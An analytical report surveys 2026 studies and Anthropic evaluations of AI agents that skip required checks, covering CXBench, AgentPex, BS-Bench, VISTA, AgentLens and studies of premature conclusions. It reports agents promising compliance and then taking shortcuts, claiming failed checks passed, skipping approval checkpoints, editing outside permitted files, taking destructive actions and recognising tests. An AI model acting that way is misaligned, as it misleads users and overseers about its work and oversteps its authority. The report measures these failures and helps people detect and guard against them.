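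Two outside organizations, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK AI Security Institute, ran Petri, an open-source audit that works with models from different developers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 tied with other recent Claude models for the best score on nearly every measure. But the six measures cover areas such as deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse, and none isolates destructive actions, so the comparison doesn't show whether models from OpenAI or Google check more carefully before deleting something than Claude models do.

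A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The UK institute gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one a synthetic copy, and asked which was real. Mythos 5 chose correctly 84% of the time and Mythos Preview 72%, compared with 50% for guessing. The transcripts came from tests of research sabotage, so the figures may not apply to tests of deletion. A model that can spot a test when asked also won't necessarily suspect one unprompted. Anthropic found no dramatic change in Mythos 5's behaviour when it suppressed the model's internal signs of suspicion. That makes it less likely that such suspicion was hiding gross misconduct, but there could still be a small effect on a rate that is already below 1%.

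When Anthropic first let its staff use Mythos Preview, it didn't know how much risk the early versions posed. It says this was because its automated audits struggled to imitate long sessions on networked computers, where the incidents occurred. Anthropic has since added more realistic tests, but says such behaviour is still difficult to evaluate outside real use.

Monitoring of real use avoids that problem, but its rates can understate the risk. For Mythos 5, Anthropic found attempts to get around restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single output, and a session can contain hundreds. At exactly 0.01%, a session of 200 completions would have about a 2% chance of including such an attempt, if the attempts were independent. Actions based on untested beliefs are probably harder to detect than these attempts, because the command looks normal and the only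 sign of the mistake is that the agent didn't run a query to check first.

Even a low rate produces many incidents when people use agents heavily. Suppose people run a million agent sessions a day and 1% of them resemble the simulated production test. At Mythos Preview's rate of 0.3%, the expected number of destructive actions is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.003 = 30 a day

or about 11,000 a year. Both assumptions are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. Anthropic also mentions flagging 1–2% of sessions as destructive, apparently in its own internal use. Applied to a million sessions, that would be 10,000 to 20,000 a day, although the category includes lesser offences such as bypassing an automatic check in Git.

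Better models also attract more use and riskier work. Anthropic compares Mythos Preview to a skilled mountain guide, who may endanger clients more than a careless novice because people hire the skilled guide for harder climbs. Total failures fell about tenfold between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but the number of failures would stay about the same if people gave the newer model ten times as much of this work.

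## Experiments on whether agents do the checks they are told to do

Researchers can measure skipped checks by giving an agent a written procedure and comparing it with a log of what the agent did. This is a more direct measure than Anthropic's counts of destructive actions. Studies from 2026 using this method report failure rates from a few per cent to 100%, and much of the variation comes from how they define failure.

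### Right results, wrong procedures

Suppose a customer tells a bank about an unauthorised payment, and two agents file identical disputes. Under a US rule called Regulation E, a bank that wants written confirmation of a spoken report must say so at the time and give the address to send it to. One agent gives the customer this information and the other doesn't. The bank's records end up the same, so a test that checks only those records passes both agents.

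*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields, such as banking, insurance and healthcare. A language model plays the customer. After each conversation, one program checks whether the final records are right, and another checks the order of events and the agent's permissions. A judge model then assesses the wording, for example whether the agent made misleading promises. Seven models produced 840 runs, of which 582 (69.3%) reached the right result, but only 116 (13.8% of all runs) also followed the procedure. The other 466 were false passes, which made up 55.5% of all runs and 80.1% of the runs that reached the right result.

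The bank example involves a notice the agent failed to give the customer, rather than a fact it failed to check before acting. An insurance rule in the same benchmark is closer to a required check. Agents must read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim, and they broke this rule in 47 of the false passes. Yu and colleagues took that sequence from an institution's workflow, not from the law. The agents received policy instructions but not the full grading specification, so a failure doesn't always mean that an agent ignored a clear instruction.

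The grading is strict, because failing any item, however minor, fails the whole run. But errors by the judge model probably don't explain the low pass rate. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failures but only 23 of its 33 passes, so most of the judge's mistakes were passing runs that should have failed. The judge may be less accurate on other runs, since the researchers used these 120 to refine it.

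In *Willful Disobedience*, Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026) present AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model compare them with the log. They applied it to runs from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In one airline run, a customer with seven reservations suspected that some were duplicates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked up the bookings, found the conflicts and cancelled the two that the customer chose. The benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended in the right state.

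AgentPex gave the run 85 out of 100. Among other things, it flagged the agent for announcing the cancellations without looking up the reservations again to confirm them. The run is a weak example of a skipped required check. The second lookup would have come after the cancellations, so it could have caught a command that silently failed but not a mistaken choice of flight. The requirement also came from a plan that AgentPex had generated for the task, not from the airline's rules. The score reflected remarks that AgentPex marked as too subjective or too polite, such as telling the customer that the itinerary "now makes more sense".

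AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of the 58 Claude runs that received full marks. Most of the violations it recorded for Claude, 449 of 723, were formatting violations in which the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. OpenAI's o4-mini changed customers' accounts without first doing the required identity check seven times in 140 runs. Sharma and colleagues found no such case in the runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

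### The Compliance Gap

An instruction can also specify how to carry out a check. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) describes an auditor who tells an agent to open each of fifty files individually, without scripts or helpers. The agent promises to do so, then processes them all with a single batch command. Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of runs in which a model says it complies minus the share in which its log shows it complying. A model that always promises and never complies has a gap of 100 percentage points.

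Shin's benchmark, BS-Bench, measured this with six models, all now old. In the main experiment, each model had 50 files to check, some with planted errors, and could read them one by one or use a batch tool. Shin ran every model ten times under each of four wordings of the instruction. Shin gives the default as "check these files". Of the other three, one presents the user as a senior auditor, one mentions a deadline the next day, and one explicitly forbids batch reading. The table shows the average percentage of files that each model read individually.

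| Model | Default | Batch reading forbidden | Deadline | Senior auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 | 70 | 60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 48 | 62 |

Under the default wording, no model read the files individually in any of the 60 runs, although the models said they would in at least 90% of them. Claude Sonnet 4 said it would in all ten of its runs.

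It is hard to conclude from the other columns that the models ignore such instructions in general. When the wording forbade batch reading, four of the six models read at least 90% of the files individually. In a separate experiment, one corrective message mid-session fixed the behaviour in all 30 default runs. Claude went from 0% to 100% under the deadline wording, which is odd because time pressure ought to make a shortcut more attractive. The wordings may have differed in more than the feature Shin names them for, and the paper doesn't print the full prompts. If the default prompt said no more than "check these files", the 0% would show a preference for the batch tool, not disobedience. But the promises to read each file suggest that the instruction did appear somewhere.

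Shin then tried other kinds of procedure, and average compliance varied enormously:

| Instruction | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Read each file individually | 0% |
| Find and mask personal data before analysing a file | 4% |
| Read three sources individually, compare them, then give a verdict | 20% |
| Read a file and report on it before going on to the next | 63% |
| Record the reason for each decision | 97% |

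Shin attributes the pattern to how developers train models. People who rate a model's answers like to see reasons, so training rewards a model for recording them. The raters can't see whether the model masked personal data before or after analysing a file, so training doesn't reward the right order. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper varied the reward. The results fit a simpler explanation about as well, namely that models follow a procedure when the answer would look incomplete without it. A missing reason is obvious to anyone reading the answer. When a model has to report on each file before opening the next, reading the files one at a time is also the natural way to produce the answer.

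The masking task is the closest to a required check, since the agent must look for personal data before it does anything else with the file. Agents skipped the masking in 96% of the sessions even though this task had no batch tool, which rules out the explanation that models abandon the procedure because a batch tool is more convenient.

The batch tool did affect file reading. When Shin removed it, average compliance among three models rose from 0% to 75%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini at 100% and Llama at 24%. But without the batch tool, a model can only read the files one at a time. The two perfect scores therefore show that these models were able to follow the procedure, but are weak evidence of whether they would choose to when a shortcut exists. Shin suggests that Llama's low score reflects a built-in preference for delegating, but Llama had nothing left to delegate to, so it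 seems more likely that it left most of the files unread.

Another experiment compared an honest batch tool with one that gave deceptive results. The models used both equally often. An agent that weighed the value of its checks would avoid an unreliable tool if it could notice the problem, so this is weak evidence that the models did little such weighing.

The samples are small. Zero successes in ten runs is compatible with a true compliance rate of up to about 26%. For all 60 default runs together, the upper limit is about 5%, but these runs repeated one task and are mainly evidence about that task. However, Shin also found 0% compliance in 45 default runs set in medicine, law and education. Newer models may behave differently. The newest ones that Zhao and colleagues tested always opened the second reservation before deciding whether to cancel.

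### Does training make the gap inevitable?

Shin offers a theorem to explain the gap. Let *y* be the text a model writes and *b* the tool calls it makes. The same text can accompany different tool calls. The training reward, *R*(*y*), depends only on the text, while the benefit to the user, *U*(*b*), depends only on the tool calls.

Two models might both write "I will read each file individually", but one does so and the other uses the batch tool. Their text is identical, so *R* is identical, although *U* is higher for the first. Training that maximises *R* therefore doesn't favour the model that keeps its promise. Shin adds that shortcuts take less effort, so training will produce a model that almost always promises but complies less often, which makes the expected gap greater than zero.

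The argument is sound up to the last step, where Shin concludes that a compliance gap is inevitable. The proof shows only that this kind of training allows one. The theorem's assumptions don't penalize effort, and a model that keeps its promise, and so has no gap, also earns the maximum reward. Shin's own results also suggest that the gap is avoidable, because several models went from 0% to 100% compliance when the wording changed, with no change in training.

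The assumption of a text-only reward fits a model trained on people's ratings of its answers. Developers also train agents on results, such as whether the code they write passes its tests, and those results depend on what the agent did. Yet a reward based on results can also fail to teach checking. In the earlier notation, a check changes the outcome only if the agent's belief is wrong and the check catches the error, which happens with probability *p·d*. With *p* = 0.02 and *d* = 0.95, that is

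0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019

or 1.9% of runs. In the other 98.1%, leaving false alarms aside, an agent that checks gets the same result and the same reward as one that doesn't. Any penalty for taking longer then favours the agent that skips the check. A large enough penalty for the rare disaster would reverse this, but only if training included such disasters and penalised them in proportion to the harm.

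### Can a reader detect the gap from the text?

Shin's second theorem concerns detection. It relies on the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If *f*(*y*) is a reader's verdict on the text and *I* measures the information that one quantity carries about another, then

*I*(*b*; *f*(*y*)) ≤ *I*(*b*; *y*)

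A reader can learn only as much about the behaviour as the text contains, but that may be a lot. For example, an agent might write that it "ran a batch check on all fifty files", which shows that it took a shortcut.

Shin concludes that detection is impossible by considering only the part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict, *b* − E[*b* | *y*], and assuming that this remainder is statistically independent of the text. The conclusion that no reader can recover the remainder from the text nearly restates that assumption. How much a real agent's text reveals about its behaviour is an empirical question.

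To answer it, Shin had nine people without special expertise read the text from 29 sessions and classify each as genuine, partial or false compliance. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance. The majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the model had complied. Shin treats this as confirmation of the theorem, but guessing at random among the three categories would have got about five of the 15 right on average, and the chance of getting none right would have been (2/3)^15, or 0.2%. The readers were probably reluctant to believe that any model had complied.

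Six language models given the same texts were right 40–53% of the time on average, and 60% at best. Guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time, so the texts seem to have contained some information. A program that read the tool-call logs was right at least 95% of the time.

Shin's practical advice still holds despite these objections. An agent can report a check it never ran, as Mythos 5 did with a checksum verification, but the log shows whether the call took place.

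### Coding agents that skip the prescribed audit

Newer models also skip prescribed checks. In *VISTA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had 14 coding systems, including GPT-6 astra and Claude Fable 5, build working web and Android applications from a designer's files. The instructions for web applications required the agent to read a screenshot of the design, a file describing its structure, and a text description before writing each page. The agent then had to audit the page by going through all three again and searching its own code for every named element. It had to pass eight listed checks before declaring the work finished.

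The logs contain no sign that the agent opened any screenshot in 44.5% of runs, or that it read a structure file in 20.9%. The page-by-page audit was missing in 73.0%. OpenAI's Codex can read images, so inability doesn't explain why its agents opened no screenshot in 71.1% of runs, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. Each system combines a model with a program that runs it, so the difference could come from either.

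Verification made up 20–42% of the agents' actions in the last fifth of a run, depending on the program, but they mostly ran checks of their own choosing and left out the one the instructions described. They followed other instructions well. When Guo and colleagues told two models which software framework to use, the models complied in 88.3% of runs. As with Shin's tasks, compliance was higher where it was visible in the finished product. A finished application shows which framework the agent used, but not whether the agent reopened a screenshot.

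Skipping the screenshots may have lowered the score very little. For the two models tested this way, supplying screenshots raised the overall score by only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.092 to +0.107. Either the screenshots added little to the text, or the agents didn't use them. A careful check could still have found many faults in the applications. In an audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did nothing when the tester used it.

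In 8.3% of runs, a check failed but the agent reported that it had passed. One agent building a job board wrote a script to test the login and the pages. The script stopped early because a program it needed was missing, but the agent reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded.

*AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions closer to Summer Yue's order to wait for her approval. Its 16 programming scenarios come from interviews with developers and records of real use. Many require the agent to work in numbered steps and stop for the user's confirmation at set points. Each scenario runs twice, once with a neutral simulated user and once with a rude one, and a judge model writes a review of every session.

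In at least 15 of 32 reviews of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the judge reported that the agent had skipped or merged steps, made edits or run tests before approval, or failed to stop at a mandatory checkpoint. In one session it jumped from step 2 to step 8. In at least 10 reviews, the judge reported that the agent had not verified as instructed, for example by running a narrower test than the user had requested or claiming that all checks had passed when some had failed.

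These counts describe one model, whose average score for following instructions was 52 out of 100, compared with 75 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 70 for GPT-5.5 in the same agent program. With only 32 sessions, a count of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 64%. The judging is also less certain than a count of tool calls. Podivilov and colleagues have not published a formal comparison between their judge and human reviewers. When they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of sessions, the two disagreed about the winner in 23% of comparisons, mostly because each favoured the agent from its own model family. The benchmark's makers also sell the coding assistant that runs the top-ranked system.

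A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests why an agent might gain from skipping steps. V4 Flash skipped required pauses and changed files outside its permitted set more often than V4 Pro did. It also completed more work within the fixed time, partly because it generated text more than twice as fast. Both models passed the automated tests in 28 of 32 sessions, so they would tie in a ranking based on those tests.

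### Why the rates differ so widely

The table compares the main figures as failure rates. Each describes its own test and the particular models in it.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shin | Not reading files individually, default wording | 100% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Breaking any extracted rule in a run with full marks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% |
| Guo and colleagues | No page-by-page audit | 73% |
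| Yu and colleagues | Right result, but at least one procedural requirement broken | 55.5% |
| Podivilov and colleagues | Skipped steps, early edits or missed checkpoints, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | At least 47% |
| Guo and colleagues | Reporting a failed check as passed | 8.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Changing an account without verifying identity, o4-mini | At most 5% |
| Shin | Not recording reasons for decisions | 3% |

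One cause of the spread is the number of rules. If a run is subject to *k* rules and an agent breaks each one independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

AgentPex extracted 104 rules about messages and the order of steps for the airline run. If an agent broke each rule independently in only 1.7% of its runs, it would still break at least one rule in 83% of them. Real violations are not independent, and a single formatting rule accounted for most of Claude's. Either way, an operator can learn almost nothing from the 83% figure about how often the agent skips a particular check.

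Scoring choices also affect pass rates. In CXBench, software normally submits a dispute or claim once the customer has confirmed it. When Yu and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 with the power to submit directly, the share of runs that passed on both result and procedure fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Most of that fall came from checks that penalised the agent for submitting directly, even though this version of the test allowed it. Without those checks, the pass rate was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance.

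Agents also have more chances to fail in some studies than in others. VISTA's 8.3% rate of false success reports is several times the 1.8% that Anthropic found in everyday use of Fable 5, but every VISTA run required a long list of checks, and many everyday requests don't call for any.

None of these experiments varied the stakes while keeping the instruction and the evidence the same. Most of the high rates of skipped checks come from work that is easy to redo, such as reading files or building a test application. Skipping a check there does little harm, and agents might skip fewer checks before deleting a database. They could also skip more if they follow the instruction less closely as a session gets longer.

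The identity check most closely matches a required check before a consequential action, and its failure rate is among the lowest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed the check in 140 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%. Not every conversation involved an account change, so the rate among those that did could be higher.

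## How an early conclusion takes over from the evidence

Agents often skip checks they are able to do. One explanation is that the agent no longer treats the question as open when the check is due, because it has reached a premature conclusion, a belief it acts on before gathering the evidence that would confirm or refute it. Researchers have studied parts of this process in laboratory tasks, but none of these tasks involves an irreversible action.

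### How a guess comes to look like a finding

An agent's prompt accumulates the model's own statements alongside tool results, and both shape its next action. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out "the old orders database", and the agent writes that it will remove the old test copy, although nobody told it that the database was a test copy. The prompt shows that the model wrote this, but not that it was a guess. The agent might next check how large the database is, instead of which applications are connected to it, and record the result as the size of the test copy. After a few such steps, the log contains several statements that rely on the guess, but no test of it.

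Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change the agent's belief:

odds after = odds before × P(result | test copy) / P(result | live database)

If a live database is as likely to have that size as a test copy, the ratio is 1 and the belief should stay the same. An agent that treated each such result as twice as likely for a test copy would go from even odds to 32 to 1, or 97% confidence, after five results that provided no evidence. But such overcounting is a poor explanation for skipping a very cheap check. In the earlier example of a $1 query, skipping made sense only if the chance of error was below 1 in 158,000, and the agent would need 18 such results to become that confident. More plausibly, the agent stopped considering whether the database might be live.

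An early conclusion can affect the outcome in several ways. In anchoring, the agent has the decisive evidence but gives it too little weight because of something it read or wrote earlier, just as a forensic examiner may be swayed by knowing which answer the police expect. In selective search, the early belief determines which evidence the agent collects. The Claude model that monitored a software release searched this selectively, though perhaps not because of an early belief. It watched for a single error name and missed 77,000 errors with other names. An agent can also infer what a system must look like and never inspect it, as the PocketOS agent said it had done. Showing the agent the decisive record should help if it never found the record, but may not help if it is anchored.

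### Reasoning in place of looking

*Towards Structured, State-Aware, and Execution-Grounded Reasoning for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) distinguishes the system state, which is the actual condition of the software, from the agent state, which is the agent's current understanding of it. Many agents have no separate record of the system to check their understanding against. According to *Code as Agent Harness* (2026), in most of the multi-agent coding systems it surveys, each agent reconstructs the program's state from the conversation. Such an agent cannot reliably detect a mistake in its reconstruction, because the conversation may contain the same mistake.

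More reasoning can make the problem worse. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent built at Amazon Web Services and run about 154,000 times with 38 models. It says that a model that reasons for too long starts to assume things about its environment instead of verifying them, and may then skip necessary validation. Amazon Science's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* adds that such assumptions can be consistent with one another and still not match the real system. Consistent reasoning is therefore poor evidence that an agent has checked its environment.

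Gupta and colleagues present this as an engineering observation, not a measured effect. *‘We may be flying blind’* (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026) turns it into a rule that longer reasoning leads to more drift, which goes further than the observation supports. Hard tasks lead to both long reasoning and mistakes, so finding long reasoning and mistakes together would not show that one causes the other. A test would vary the permitted length of reasoning on the same task and count how many checks the agent makes.

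The team responded by pushing models to use their tools. Telling Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls helped. Given the same instruction, Gemini and Grok models often made empty calls until they reached 50. These calls were ceremonial checks, and they show why the number of tool calls is a bad measure of verification. Gemini and Grok models did better when told simply to use tools as much as possible.

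Agents may also carry on when they lack information they need. In an experiment in *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026), agents performed a chain of additions in which some steps used their own earlier answers. At step 7 they needed their first and fifth answers, but only the fifth was still in the prompt. One agent answered 3,090, when the correct sum was 6,392. Others acknowledged the gap but used an invalid substitute. Later steps could use the wrong number and spread the error. The log doesn't show whether the agent that answered 3,090 noticed that anything was missing. Anyone reading only the answers couldn't distinguish that guess from a calculated result.

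### Signs of settling inside the model

In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for internal signs that an agent had settled on a course. They tested Llama-3.1-70B, an older model whose internal activity they could record, on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require looking up facts. Half were easy yes-or-no comparisons, and half were hard questions that needed at least two searches. Each of the agent's steps consisted of a thought, an action and the result. Mehta and Datta ran each question ten times, with some randomness in the model's choices, and obtained 988 usable runs.

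At each step they recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes while generating text. For two runs with states *h*₁ and *h*₂ at the same step, the similarity is

cos(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (*h*₁ · *h*₂) / (|*h*₁| |*h*₂|)

which equals 1 when the two lists are proportional to each other. Averaging this over all pairs of runs gives each question a score. Mehta and Datta interpret a high score as a sign of "representational commitment", meaning that the runs have converged internally. They compared the score with how much the ten runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

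At step 4 the correlation between similarity and variability was −0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.51 to −0.16. Runs with similar internal states at that step tended to end up with similar lengths. This correlation accounts for about 12% of the variation between questions. The first two steps showed no such pattern. Mehta and Datta found the result by scanning 55 combinations of step and model layer, which makes a chance finding more likely, but it held after a correction for this. The correlation also appeared in two other models, and was much stronger, at −0.83, when Llama answered a second set of questions.

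Much of the link between hidden states and variability arose because the runs had read the same text. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variability better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63. After controlling for it, the correlation for hidden states was 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. Selective search could produce this pattern if an early reading led every run to the same documents, but so could a question with only one obvious thing to search for. Mehta and Datta propose replaying the same documents to every run while letting its reasoning vary, to separate the effects of what the agent retrieved and how the model processed it. The link was also confined to easy questions, where the correlation was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard questions.

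Settled runs weren't necessarily right. On 62 questions the agent was nearly always correct, and on 21 it mostly gave the same wrong answer. Similarity between runs averaged 0.90 in the first group and 0.93 in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. But the groups seem to rest on a strict scoring rule that counted only 70% of Llama's answers as correct. In a later experiment with a more forgiving rule, the unmodified agent scored 92% on 100 HotpotQA questions. At that rate, at most nine questions could have been wrong in eight or more of their ten runs, so many of the 21 "wrong" answers may have been correct but worded differently. Even so, high similarity doesn't show that an answer is right, because the score only compares runs with one another.

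Mehta and Datta also tried to cause commitment. After step 3, they told the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy, and compared this with inserting neutral filler text of the same length and with inserting nothing. Run lengths varied 28% less with the instruction than with the filler, and 15% less than with no insertion, though the 15% difference could be chance. Accuracy was 91% with the instruction, 90% with the filler and 92% with neither, so committing did not help the agent find the right answer. The filler also made hidden states more alike without making the runs more consistent, so a high similarity score can come from shared wording alone.

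Mehta and Datta call commitment premature only if the agent settles before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course. They say they never directly observed an agent reject evidence that would have corrected it. Their measure can detect that an agent has settled, but not whether it settled too soon. An operator who runs an agent several times and acts on the common answer faces the same limit, since every run may make the same mistake.

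### Options the agent stops trying

A wrong belief is especially hard to correct when acting on it keeps the agent from seeing evidence against it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent that had to give arithmetic questions to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the agent didn't know this. In each of 50 rounds, it saw how often it had used each partner and how well each had done, then chose again. Choi and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

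For comparison they used Upper Confidence Bound, a standard algorithm that tries neglected options on purpose. In its usual form, it picks the partner with the highest value of

success rate so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

where *t* is the number of rounds so far and *n* is the number of times it has used that partner. The second term is large for a partner that the algorithm has rarely tried. The algorithm mostly ended up choosing the better partner while still occasionally trying the other. The language models usually fixed on one partner within the first few rounds and kept it almost to the end. In many runs it was the worse partner.

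The two partners are hard to tell apart, so an agent can choose the worse one without being careless. Even if it tried each partner 25 times, the worse one would still be ahead about a fifth of the time. The models' error was to stop comparing after a handful of rounds. Suppose an agent tries each partner once, then always uses whichever has the better record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better partner fails its only trial and the worse one succeeds. The agent then uses the worse partner forever, because the better partner's record stays at zero and the other's never falls to zero. It never sees evidence against its choice, because that would require trying the better partner again.

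An agent has the same problem if it never queries a database because it thinks it already knows what the database is. But Choi's agents got feedback on whichever partner they chose, and locking onto the worse one for all 50 rounds would cause only five extra wrong answers on average. Instructions didn't reliably fix the problem. In a richer version of the task, agents prompted to balance trying new partners against using good ones often did worse than agents that picked at random.

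### Whether a stated verdict entrenches itself

If models simply stick to what they have said, earlier verdicts should pull later ones in the same direction. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this with 12 models and 84,088 calls. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a forum comment was appropriate or code was ready for use. Each item appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 other items whose answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

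The average shift was about five percentage points, a standardised effect size (the shift divided by its standard deviation) of 0.17. It was 0.36 for items on which the model was very unsure when asked afresh. Fifty earlier verdicts had no more effect than five, although in one follow-up a small model continued to shift somewhat. The model's usual answer changed in 15.3% of the combinations tested, though some of these changes must be due to chance. About 7% of the responses contained no readable verdict, and the overall effect almost vanishes under the least favourable assumption about them.

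Temkit's data mostly show a shift away from the prevailing verdict, although the paper describes the effect as a pull towards it. The bias score is the chance of the prevailing verdict after the history minus its chance in a fresh conversation, so conformity would make it positive, but the average is negative. For ambiguous items, Temkit's statistical model implies that the chance of a "no" fell by about 21 points after mostly negative verdicts and by 16 after a balanced history. After mostly positive verdicts, the chance of a "yes" rose by 4. All three histories therefore made the models more lenient. GPT-4.1 Nano judged one rude comment inappropriate in all ten fresh conversations, but appropriate in all ten that followed a string of mostly negative verdicts on other comments. These results are evidence that earlier judgments affect later ones, but not that a model keeps to its first answer.

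*Fragile Preferences* (2025) raises the question of whether the order in which a model sees options distorts its preferences or only breaks ties. Temkit's effect does more than break ties, because a smaller shift, of 0.15, also appeared on items the model had answered the same way in every fresh conversation.

Temkit's earlier verdicts concerned other items, while an agent's premature conclusion concerns the thing it is about to act on. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one passage suggesting guilt and one suggesting innocence, and asked for a guilt rating from 1 to 10. They reversed the order of the passages in half the trials. In half the trials, they also asked for an interim rating after the first passage. An earlier study had given people the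 same task.

The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating passage came last.

| Who rated | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The last evidence influenced both the models and the people most, the opposite of anchoring on the first. Giving an interim rating strengthened this effect. Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have anchored on its own interim rating, but they didn't test this, and it fits only half of their results. When the exonerating passage came first, the interim rating was presumably low and should have pulled the final rating down, but GPT-4o's average rose from 4.77 to 6.04.

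Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, asked for judgments either while presenting the evidence or only at the end. In people, this timing can affect whether early or late evidence carries more weight. Many models diverged from the human pattern, and newer models had stronger positional biases than their predecessors. In the study's legal cases, however, GPT-5.2's order effect was much smaller than GPT-4o's, so the trend may depend on the task. Designers therefore can't assume that evidence ordered to help people will also help a model.

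### From laboratory tasks to deletions

In both verdict studies, the experimenter gave the model all the evidence. The models did not stick to their first answer, and in the legal cases they gave too much weight to what came last. Agents in real use choose what to read, and Choi's agents went wrong because they stopped trying one of the options. This suggests that an early conclusion is harmful mainly because the agent then never reads the decisive evidence. If so, a query just before the deletion would often work, because its result would be the most recent thing the agent had read. There are clear exceptions, such as the agents in SEAM that had read about the danger of the hot tub and booked it anyway.

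Applying these findings to irreversible actions is a large extrapolation. A wrong answer to a trivia question does no damage, so an agent that settles on one early may be sensibly saving effort. Like the experiments on prescribed checks, these studies didn't vary how much harm a mistake would do, so they don't show whether an agent would search longer before deleting something. The results also may not hold for current agents, which are far ahead of Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.

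The existing results therefore make premature conclusions a plausible cause of skipped checks, but they can't be used to estimate how many deletions those conclusions cause. An experiment in a simulated system could measure the effect. Half the runs would start with a log in which the agent had already called a live database a test copy, and the other half would start with a neutral log. In both, the same query would reveal that the database was live. If agents given the mistaken log ran the query less often, the early conclusion would be suppressing the search. If they ran it equally often but deleted the database more often after reading the result, they would be anchored to the early conclusion. Repeating the runs with a database that anyone could restore in a minute would show whether irreversibility makes agents more careful.

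## How the instruction to check gets lost on the way to the action

An agent can also skip a check because the instruction no longer influences it by the time it acts. Operators usually give such instructions at the start, and the action may come hundreds of tool calls later. By then, a lot of other text may have followed the instruction, or a summary may have left it out. The decision may also fall to another agent that lacks a fact the instruction depends on.

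### Prohibitions and requirements in long sessions

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 12 models through 4,416 simulated debugging sessions. On the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules, three requiring something in every reply and five forbidding something. The user then kept asking it to continue and, between turns 5 and 25, requested a long incident report. A program checked the report against each rule.

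In the best-known result, Mistral Large 3's compliance with a single prohibition, a ban on bullet points, fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. The table shows two models' compliance with all eight rules, in percent, with 30 runs per figure.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 → 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
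| Begin with a status label | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 |
| No headers | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 |
| Never use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

The models followed most of the prohibitions well, and Qwen broke one requirement more often than it broke four of the five prohibitions. The bullet-point ban was easy to break because a model can violate it on any line of a long report, while one mention of the incident number satisfies the requirement. Gamage gives rule-by-rule results for only four of the 12 models, and one of those, Gemma 4 31B, followed nearly every rule at every depth.

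Gamage's explanation is that a rule competes for the model's attention with a growing amount of other text. To separate the effect of length from that of content, Gamage added definitions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), to some runs and neutral definitions of similar length to others. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tool definitions raised the share of runs with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points, and the neutral definitions accounted for 38% of that rise. In Llama 3.3 70B, the rise was 7.3 points, and the neutral definitions accounted for none of it. Content therefore seems to matter more than length, at least in these two models. But there are no rule-by-rule results for either model, so these runs don't show whether added text weakens prohibitions more than requirements.

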